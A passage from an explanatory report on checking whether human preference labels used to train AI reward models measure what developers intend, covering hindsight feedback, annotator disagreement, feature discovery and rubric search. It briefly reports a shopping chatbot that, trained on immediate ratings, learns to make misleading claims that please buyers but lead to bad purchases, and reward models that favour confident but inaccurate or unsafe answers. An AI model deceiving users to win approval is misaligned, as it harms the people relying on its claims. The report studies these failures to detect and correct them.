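Here b is the shopper's belief about the world after the conversation, and P describes the world independently of what the chatbot said. A false claim can raise the first value by changing the shopper's belief. It can affect the second value only by changing what the shopper does, and a bad purchase lowers that value.

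For example, a suitable purchase could score 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If a false claim makes a shopper 90% sure that an unsuitable television is suitable, buying it seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but is actually worth −1.

Waiting for real consequences would slow training, and some consequences would harm people. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the shopper's decision, its result and the shopper's feedback. The simulated result can be inaccurate, but if the simulator never sees the chatbot's claims, the chatbot gains nothing by making misleading ones. In the simulations, ordinary training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the true value to the shopper fell below zero. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and true value.

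They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios. Each person talked to one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
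| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who compared only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. In the hindsight ratings, one chatbot scored more than a point higher. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of the decision.

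Preference labels record which answer people ranked higher, so an analyst should test them by counting how often people reverse their choice after seeing the consequences. A fall in ratings alone doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because people would still prefer the same answers if hindsight lowered every rating by a point. The analyst should also check which attributes the newly rejected answers share. If people mostly turn against confident answers, the original labels probably overvalued confidence, while reversals spread evenly across all kinds of answer suggest random error.

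This check requires accurate simulated consequences, even though the training method can tolerate some error in them. If a simulator wrongly shows that a good product failed, the analyst would count a sound preference as a mistake. Shopping is also an easy case, because the buyer has one requirement and a product either meets it or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

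### Where outcome data run out

As with expert judgments, analysts need outcomes for only a sample of cases, but each one can be expensive or slow to collect. Li and colleagues needed three semesters to collect theirs. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial, and cutting the rate to $50 probably contributed to the selection problems in the second.

Outcomes are hard to trace to individual answers. An exam score reflects a whole term of teaching and study, so the effect of one explanation from an AI tutor is usually too small to detect. Analysts can use exam scores to compare versions of the tutor, but seldom to decide which of two answers an annotator should have preferred. Runnable code and questions with known answers are exceptions, because analysts can check each answer directly.

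Developers can't see the outcomes of many requests. Someone who asks how to approach a difficult conversation may never report how it went, and the people who do report may differ from those who don't. If users of one version answer a follow-up survey more often than users of another, random assignment no longer guarantees that the respondents are comparable. Analysts should check response rates by version before they compare outcomes. They also shouldn't apply results from coding or exam preparation to emotional advice just because the same reward model scores both.

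A measured outcome can also be a proxy. Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is correct, and a good exam score may not mean that a student will remember the material. The risk grows if developers train on the outcome, because it then becomes a label that can miss part of the target. Northcutt and colleagues hid the final test from their AI tutors and told them not to speculate about its contents, so that the tutors could not teach to the test. Choosing several outcomes before the study begins makes it harder to overlook where an outcome differs from the target, or to report only the measure that happened to improve.

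### When the immediate preference is the target

One objection to outcome checks is that they replace what people want with what researchers think is good for them. This is sometimes true. If someone asks for a joke and laughs, nothing that happens later could show that the joke wasn't funny. The same holds for the tone of a birthday message or a choice between two names for a cat. In such cases an immediate preference measures the right thing, though it can still be unreliable.

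People can also reasonably want more than the outcome a researcher measured. One developer told METR, "I really like using AI!" If AI makes work more pleasant, a developer may prefer it even when it saves no time. That preference is valid evidence about enjoyment, even though the first trial shows it was poor evidence about speed. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues chose to measure willingness to apologize, but someone who wanted comfort after an argument might not accept that as the measure of a good reply.

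Hindsight feedback addresses part of the objection because the person who received the answer still makes the judgment, but with more information. In the shopping study, the researchers assigned each person's requirement, but buyers decided for themselves whether to keep the product. If someone would withdraw a preference after learning that the answer was false, the immediate preference was a proxy for something else. If they would keep it, an analyst needs a separate reason, such as harm to another person, to count the label as wrong.

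Developers can therefore state the target separately for different kinds of request, and use outcomes only where the target depends on what happens after the choice. But a single reward model usually learns from all the requests together, so a preference for warmth that suits a birthday message may also raise the score of a flattering answer about a serious conflict, where the user wanted an honest opinion.

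## Interpreting disagreement between annotators

Annotators often choose different answers to the same request, for several reasons. Suppose ten annotators compare two answers to a question about quitting a job, and six choose A while four choose B. Some may have clicked carelessly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that unmonitored annotators will give random labels to save effort. Others may have wavered between two close answers and would choose differently tomorrow. Some may hold a stable view, such as that advice should be short. Some may have taken "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Others may have had no preference, but the form required a choice.

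These causes call for different responses.

| Cause | If the annotator sees the pair again | If the form offers "no preference" | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Often corrects the choice | Usually still picks an answer | Check attention, collect more votes |
| Wavering | Sometimes reverses | Usually still picks an answer | Collect more votes and average them |
| Stable difference of view | Chooses the same answer | Picks an answer | Decide whose view the target includes |
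| Different reading of the instruction | Chooses the same answer | Picks an answer | Rewrite the instruction |
| No preference | Reverses about half the time | Takes the option | Record a tie or drop the pair |

Collecting more votes reduces the effect of carelessness and indecision. But if two groups of annotators firmly disagree, more votes only give a more precise estimate of each group's size.

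### Reasons found in the answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

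They then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages total more than 100%.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
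| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long. A HelpSteer2 user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

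Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than annotator error. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that datasets should preserve this variation for its own sake. They distinguish it from annotation error, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction, and cite the *Diverging Preferences* results as evidence that pure annotation error explains less than a quarter of disagreements.

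The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the models' answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, but not careless clicks. The researchers examined the answers but not whether annotators would make the same choices again, so they could find a plausible reason for a disagreement without knowing whether it was the real one. For example, two answers may differ in length, but the dissenting annotator may have been distracted. The definition of a diverging pair also excluded pairs for which every annotator had only a slight preference, where wavering is most likely. When three of the researchers independently classified new samples, they agreed only moderately on the causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

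The taxonomy is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Frequent disagreement over length suggests that the instructions should specify how much detail users want, and disagreement over refusals suggests that the developer needs a refusal policy.

Ordinary training hides disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. An LLM judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of pairs with strong agreement. They also trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. Given one diverging MultiPref pair and one pair with strong agreement, such a model identified the diverging one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard model and 50% for guessing. Analysts can use the predicted spread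 to flag pairs for closer study, but not to determine why annotators disagree.

### What anonymous votes leave out

Collecting more data of the usual kind would not explain why annotators disagree. That data consists of anonymous forced choices, in which the annotator must pick A or B and the dataset doesn't link that vote to the same person's other votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such choices reveal only the average preference, whatever the sample size.

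Their model separates three quantities for each pair of answers. Imagine asking one annotator about the same pair many times. Let m be the share of times they would choose A minus the share of times they would choose B. Someone who always chooses A has an m of 1, someone who always chooses B has an m of −1, and someone who chooses each equally often has an m of 0. Then:

- The average preference, μ, is the average of m across annotators. If 60% of votes go to A, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
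- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across annotators. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however much each person wavers.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is how often annotators would call the answers tied, decline to judge or say they can't compare them, if the form allowed it.

Under the model, annotators without a preference pick A or B with equal probability. Three very different situations then produce the same 50–50 vote.

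| Situation | Persistent disagreement | Same annotator reverses | Annotators who take a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers evenly between A and B | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Two different annotators disagree half the time in all three situations. A million anonymous votes would measure the 50–50 split very precisely but would not help an analyst tell which situation produced it. A test that uses only the votes to distinguish between any two of these situations must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

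An analyst needs both tests in the last two columns to tell the three situations apart. Asking the same annotator again distinguishes the firm groups from the other two situations, and letting annotators abstain distinguishes an absence of preference from the other two.

### Measuring persistent disagreement with repeats

Two votes by the same annotator are more alike than two votes by different annotators if annotators hold firmly different views, but not if they all have the same tendencies.

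To turn this into a formula, record a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Two votes have a product of −1 if they differ and +1 if they match, so the probability that they differ is half of one minus the average product. For two different annotators, the average product is μ². For two votes by the same annotator, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Therefore

$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

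$$\tau = 2\,\big(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}\big)$$

Persistent disagreement is twice the gap between how often different annotators disagree and how often the same annotator reverses.

If 60% of votes go to A, two different annotators disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Persistent disagreement could range from 0 to 0.96, depending on how often the same annotator reverses their vote.

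If two different annotators disagree 48% of the time and the same annotator reverses their own choice 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.48 − 0.10) = 0.76. These numbers would fit, for example, a population in which about 61% of people choose A 95% of the time and the other 39% choose B 95% of the time. A majority label would record A as the better answer even though a large minority reliably prefers B. The developer has to find out whether the two groups want different things or read the instruction differently.

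If the same annotator reverses 46% of the time, persistent disagreement is only 2 × (0.48 − 0.46) = 0.04. That would happen if half the annotators chose A 70% of the time and the other half chose each answer equally often. Almost all the disagreement comes from individual annotators being inconsistent. As a group, they lean slightly toward A, but they differ so little in stable ways that a reward model personalized to each of them would have very little to learn.

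Repeats put an upper limit on the share with no preference, but they don't measure it. Someone who picks at random reverses half the time, so that share can't be more than twice the reversal rate. A reversal rate of 10% limits it to 20%. A reversal rate of 46% limits it only to 92%, but a 60–40 vote lowers the limit to 80%, because if more than 80% of responses were random, the rest could not produce a split that uneven. The true share could therefore be anything from 0 to 80%, and the analyst needs to let annotators abstain to find it.

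Letting annotators mark two answers as tied shows how many forced choices would have been arbitrary. Human preference datasets rarely offer this option because a tie seems to convey nothing useful about the answers, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers that a chatbot wrote with and without access to their personal information. They judged 18% of the pairs "about the same", although the researchers had chosen pairs whose answers differed substantially.

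### Where the formula can mislead

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data that matched their assumptions, and real annotators may not fit them. For example, an annotator who remembers an earlier choice may repeat it to appear consistent. That lowers the reversal rate and makes disagreement look more persistent than it is.

Annotators without a preference may choose by habit rather than at random. If they always click the answer on the left, they will repeat their choice when shown the same pair again in the same order, and will seem to have firm views. Swapping the order for the second viewing would make them reverse their choice, but it would not affect the choices of annotators who habitually pick the longer answer.

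Interpreting disagreement on a single pair also takes many votes. Saravanan and colleagues derive sample sizes that guarantee a correct choice between averaging away noise, personalizing, and asking for more information. If persistent disagreement and the no-preference share each lie 0.2 away from the cutoffs between these options, the guarantee for one pair at 95% confidence requires about 3,800 repeated judgments, 15,300 ordinary votes and 240 votes with an abstain option. These are cautious upper limits, and far fewer were enough in the simulations. But the simulations still used 512 ordinary votes per pair, while preference datasets usually have only a few.

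Analysts can instead average over many pairs, because the formula also holds for averages. If 1,000 repeated judgments from many annotators give a reversal rate near 30%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The margin doubles to about 0.06 for average persistent disagreement, if the analyst already knows precisely how often different annotators disagree. As with expert judgments, a larger dataset doesn't require more repeated judgments. Both rates must come from the same pairs or from random samples of the same collection. Analysts should also report separate averages for different kinds of prompt, since annotators may disagree about coding questions and political questions for different reasons.

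Few existing datasets allow this calculation. Many include only one label per pair, and Xu and colleagues urge developers to release each annotator's choices. Even those records are not enough if no annotator judged the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. But each participant judged answers to their own queries, so there is no rate of disagreement between people to compare with this figure.

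In the same test, participants repeated 73.9% of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 they had called "slightly better". These samples are so small that chance could explain the difference. The researchers nevertheless evaluated their models only on the stronger preferences. That probably removes some noise, but it also removes preferences that were real but weak.

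### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

In a 1964 study of American public opinion, Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar instability in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

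Neither dataset had planned repeats, so the researchers searched for near-repeats. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. They counted two prompts as near-repeats if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. If one annotator's scores for two near-repeats differed by at least 15 points, the researchers counted the scores as inconsistent.

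By this measure, 136 of 683 matched pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both percentages are rough estimates of how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical answers. The answers differed in the other 71, so different scores may have been justified. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, at the same similarity threshold, gave a rate of about 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the analyst includes.

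The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because the researchers themselves judged that four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the ratings. On the other three pairs, which asked for the same thing in different words, 29.2% of rating pairs differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The ratings on these three pairs are better evidence that wording affects judgments, though three pairs is a small sample.

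In 44 PRISM cases, the same annotator rated the same answer by the same model to the same prompt more than once, which was the closest thing to a true repeat. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. It's hard to see how a stable view about greetings would explain those scores, but the ratings came from full conversations, so the context may have differed.

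The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to annotators having no real attitude, 14 to preferences they formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. They based these categories on the content of the exchange, since they couldn't observe what annotators were thinking. Because they selected the 44 cases for score differences of at least 15 points, the cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often.

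Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. If that difference reflects unreliable judgment by the less consistent annotators, simple averaging makes the labels too permissive.

However, this analysis measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. It didn't repeat questions. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations would therefore count as less consistent than someone who rates them all at 90. Some verdicts would also change with any smaller group of annotators. In the paper's simulations, which drew five annotators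 at a time, 17 verdicts changed when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure is therefore good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but weaker evidence that the remaining verdicts are more valid.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models, but they describe an inexpensive way to collect repeat annotations. Developers show each annotator 5–8% of their items again, after at least 20 other items and preferably in another session. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to notice someone who answers at random. For someone who reverses their answer 20% of the time, however, 20 repeats estimate that rate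 with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

A dataset could pass all these tests and still have invalid labels. For example, if the annotators all prefer assertive answers, they will repeat their choices and seldom abstain, and persistent disagreement will be close to zero.

An annotator can also apply the wrong meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. If all annotators choose the supportive meaning when the developer intended the informative one, they will agree on the wrong target. If they split among the three meanings, the formula measures persistent disagreement, as it would if they understood the instruction the same way but valued different things.

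Developers can test whether annotators disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently by giving a randomly chosen half of them a clearer definition. If disagreement falls sharply in that half, different interpretations probably caused much of it. The definition should explain the word without dictating every tradeoff. Otherwise annotators may follow it against their own views, and a real difference in values would look like a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10–20 annotators about how they interpreted the criteria and reached their judgments.

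Differential item functioning is a statistical sign that a question works differently for different groups. Test designers look for it by comparing people of equal ability. If men and women with the same overall score have different chances of answering one question correctly, that question may depend on something other than ability. The comparison of Black and White patients within the same band of risk scores follows similar logic.

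For preference data, suppose annotators in two countries judge answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. The analyst groups answers that received the same marks on the first three criteria. If annotators in one country call 80% of the answers in such a group helpful, and those in the other call only 55% helpful, annotators in the two countries probably interpret "helpful" differently. Reading the answers they disagree on may show why. If those answers are mostly warm and reassuring, annotators in one country may be treating helpfulness as emotional support.

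The comparison doesn't establish which group understood the word as the developer intended. It also requires the other questions to work the same way in both groups, and it can miss differences in interpretation that are unrelated to any recorded characteristic. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used a related test on hate speech annotators and found that their response patterns differed with age and personality. The researchers note that these patterns don't directly show how the annotators' beliefs about hate speech differed.

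Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply such methods to nine language models that rated social media comments on ten questions, ranging from how respectful a comment was to whether it called for genocide. They use a Rasch model, which separates the properties of the comment, the question and the rater. In slightly changed notation, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{category } k)}{P(\text{category } k-1)} = \theta - d - s - h_k$$

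Here θ is how hateful the comment is, d is how hateful a comment must be to receive a high rating on this question, and s is the rater's reluctance to give high ratings. The threshold for category k is h_k, and the thresholds should rise from one category to the next, so that "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree".

On the question about violence, the models agreed well, scoring 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But an analyst who checked only agreement would have missed that their thresholds for the answer categories were out of order, which meant that a higher category did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment.

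Adding a term for the group that a comment targets shows whether a rater scores equally hateful comments differently depending on which group they target. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, all nine models rated comments targeting Muslims as more hateful than the models' general severity predicted, and most rated comments targeting gay people as less hateful than predicted. Sachdeva and Boudol took each comment's hatefulness from earlier human ratings, so the results show where the models differ from people. A bias in the human ratings could produce the same pattern.

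Expert review can detect a bias that every annotator shares. Such a bias would be hidden in the pairs on which annotators agreed unanimously, so reviewing only the pairs on which they split could miss it. If experts reviewed 200 unanimous choices and preferred the rejected answer in 30 of them, the estimated error rate would be 15%, with a margin of about five percentage points.

Experts disagree too, so one expert's opinion is not conclusive. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected judgments from three experts on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, so expert review will probably settle more questions of fact than of taste. An analyst can show some pairs to the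 same expert twice to learn how much of the experts' disagreement persists.

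## Describing in words what preference labels reward

Expert review can show that annotators often chose the worse answer without explaining why. Nobody can find the reason by reading hundreds of thousands of pairs. Analysts need short statements of what the labels reward, such as "annotators favor confident answers", that they can compare with the written target.

### Confident answers and missed errors

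Analysts can get such a statement by guessing it and then testing it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, suspected that annotators trust a confident tone. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some answers and cautious in others. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors they noticed, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

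| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind, so they may have found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones by chance. But chance could not easily explain the 22-percentage-point gap between the researchers' count and the crowdworkers' count for assertive answers.

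Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this could mean either that people reward assertiveness or that good answers seem more assertive to them. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. In a separate experiment, the researchers estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

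This approach can confirm a suspicion, but it can't find a bias that nobody has thought of. Newer methods search the data for candidates.

### From pairs of answers to named features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts without a list of suspected biases. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a short list of features that people can try to name.

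The researchers first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. An embedding model then converted each remaining answer into 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

The autoencoder compresses this difference into 32 feature values, sets all but about four of them to zero, and uses the remaining values to approximate the original difference. With so few values available, the approximation is best when each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs. A positive value means answer A has more of some attribute, and a negative value means answer B does. The autoencoder never uses the annotators' choices.

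At this point the features are only numbers. To describe one in words, the researchers gave a language model five pairs with high values of that feature and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this with other pairs to get five candidate descriptions. A second language model then read 300 new pairs and judged which answer fit each description better. The researchers kept the description whose judgments correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remained. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data, only 4.9 remained.

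The last step brings in the annotators' choices. For each feature, the researchers fitted the regression

$$P(\text{annotator chooses } A) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature goes with being chosen, among pairs with the same difference in length. Without the length term, many of the strongest features would simply be versions of "is longer".

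The researchers report each result as a change in win rate, which is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the attribute than its rival, minus its chance when the rival has more. Because they randomized the order of the answers, a change of −31 points means that when two answers are equally long, the one with more of the attribute wins roughly 35% of the time.

The method suits large datasets because most of the heavy computation doesn't grow with the number of labels. Checking five descriptions for each of 32 features, with 300 pairs per description, takes 48,000 short judgments by a language model, whether the dataset has ten thousand pairs or a million. Only the embedding step has to process every answer.

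### What a dataset can measure and what annotators express

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A preference is measurable in a dataset only if the two answers in a pair sometimes differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of marriage, analysts can't tell from the labels whether annotators prefer secular or traditional views. An expressed preference is a difference that also predicts which answer annotators chose.

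Two of the datasets show that the way developers generate the answers affects how those answers differ. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values. Those answers had a fairly consistent style but differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment.

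A developer can use the answers alone to find which preferences a dataset can measure, before paying any annotators. If the target includes honesty about uncertainty and no feature concerns uncertainty, the developer may need to generate more varied answers. The existing answers may still differ in how they express uncertainty, because 32 features can't cover every difference. Expanding the autoencoder to 128 features on the Community Alignment dataset raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72, although a larger share of the features were redundant or hard to describe.

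### What the labels in seven datasets reward

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. LMArena collects votes from people who compare chatbots on a public website. Preferences in the Reddit dataset are inferred from upvotes on comments. The others are Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. The table gives some results for the five datasets that the researchers discuss most.

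| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Pairs in which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps, not advice about mindset | +17 points | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points | 23% |
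| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points | 23% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement, not guidance | +10 points | 18% |

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF annotators also prefer answers that refuse violent or illegal requests, whereas LMArena users penalize refusal more than any other feature. Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model, and the conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways.

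The researchers compared the features with a conventional reward model trained on the same choices to see how much the features explain. They measured predictive performance with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The researchers calculated that the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

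Results for individual datasets vary widely around that average. In the first version of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that the features recovered 93% of the improvement on LMArena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A list of harmless-looking features would therefore be fairly reassuring about LMArena but much less so about HH-RLHF, where the list leaves out most of what the reward model uses.

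The researchers also compared the features with the reasons Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. A language model judged that at least one of the pair's four active features matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is moderate support for the method. The model's instructions were to count a match if both mentioned the same attribute, even if the feature described it as absent and the annotator liked its presence. The comparison therefore tests whether the features identify the attributes annotators mentioned, but not whether they show which way those attributes affected the choice.

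Some preferences also vary between people. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the researchers could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator. Annotators differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single reward model trained on these labels would favor lists for everyone.

### Reversing votes against refusals

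Analysts can trace a named feature back to particular pairs, read them, and relabel them if necessary. On LMArena, the pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature typically had one answer that declined a toxic request and another that complied, and users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained new reward models and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. A reward model trained on the original votes scored only 8.9% on the safety questions, which suggests that it had learned to favor unsafe answers. With 1,000 votes reversed, the score rose to 46.2%. Scores on other subjects, including math and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

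The same votes determine LMArena's public rankings. When the researchers recalculated the rankings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A proxy label can therefore mislead both developers who train on the votes and people who use them to choose a model.

### Searching for the rubric behind a reward model

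Analysts can also start from the finished reward model. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues) describes ARGO, a method that OpenAI published in March 2026. ARGO searches for a rubric, or set of written grading criteria, that makes an LLM judge prefer the same answers as the reward model. The rubric is a readable approximation of what the reward model rewards.

For prompt x and answers a and b, the reward model gives a probability that a is better. The judge gives its own probability after reading the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimizes the average mismatch:

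$$\min_{\text{rubric}} \; E_{x,a,b}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(a \succ b \mid x),\; p_{\text{judge}}(a \succ b \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reward model's probability is p and the judge's is q, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer a an 80% chance of being better. The mismatch is zero if the judge also gives 80%, about 0.19 if it gives 50%, and about 0.83 if it gives 20%. A disagreement over a near tie adds little to the mismatch. If the reward model gives 55% and the judge 45%, the mismatch is only 0.02. The search therefore concentrates on the comparisons where the reward model is most confident.

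ARGO trains a language model to write rubrics by repeating four steps:

1. The language model writes several candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the results match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward rubrics that score well.
4. The system rewrites the language model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

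Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on preferences from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for general users ranked relevance first, followed by concrete content such as code or lists, which was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It ranked accuracy fourth, and also favored a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The experts' rubric ranked giving exactly what the user asked for first and accuracy second. It penalized invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

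If the target is a correct answer, the first rubric describes a likely gap between the label and the target. A policy trained on that reward model could learn to produce exactly what users ask for while making errors they don't notice, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. However, the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast between the rubrics doesn't show how the people themselves differ. To find that out, an analyst would have both groups judge the same pairs.

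ARGO also exposed a gap in a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgments of how pages looked. Its rubric ranked content, layout and typography above whether the page worked. In one comparison, the reward model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

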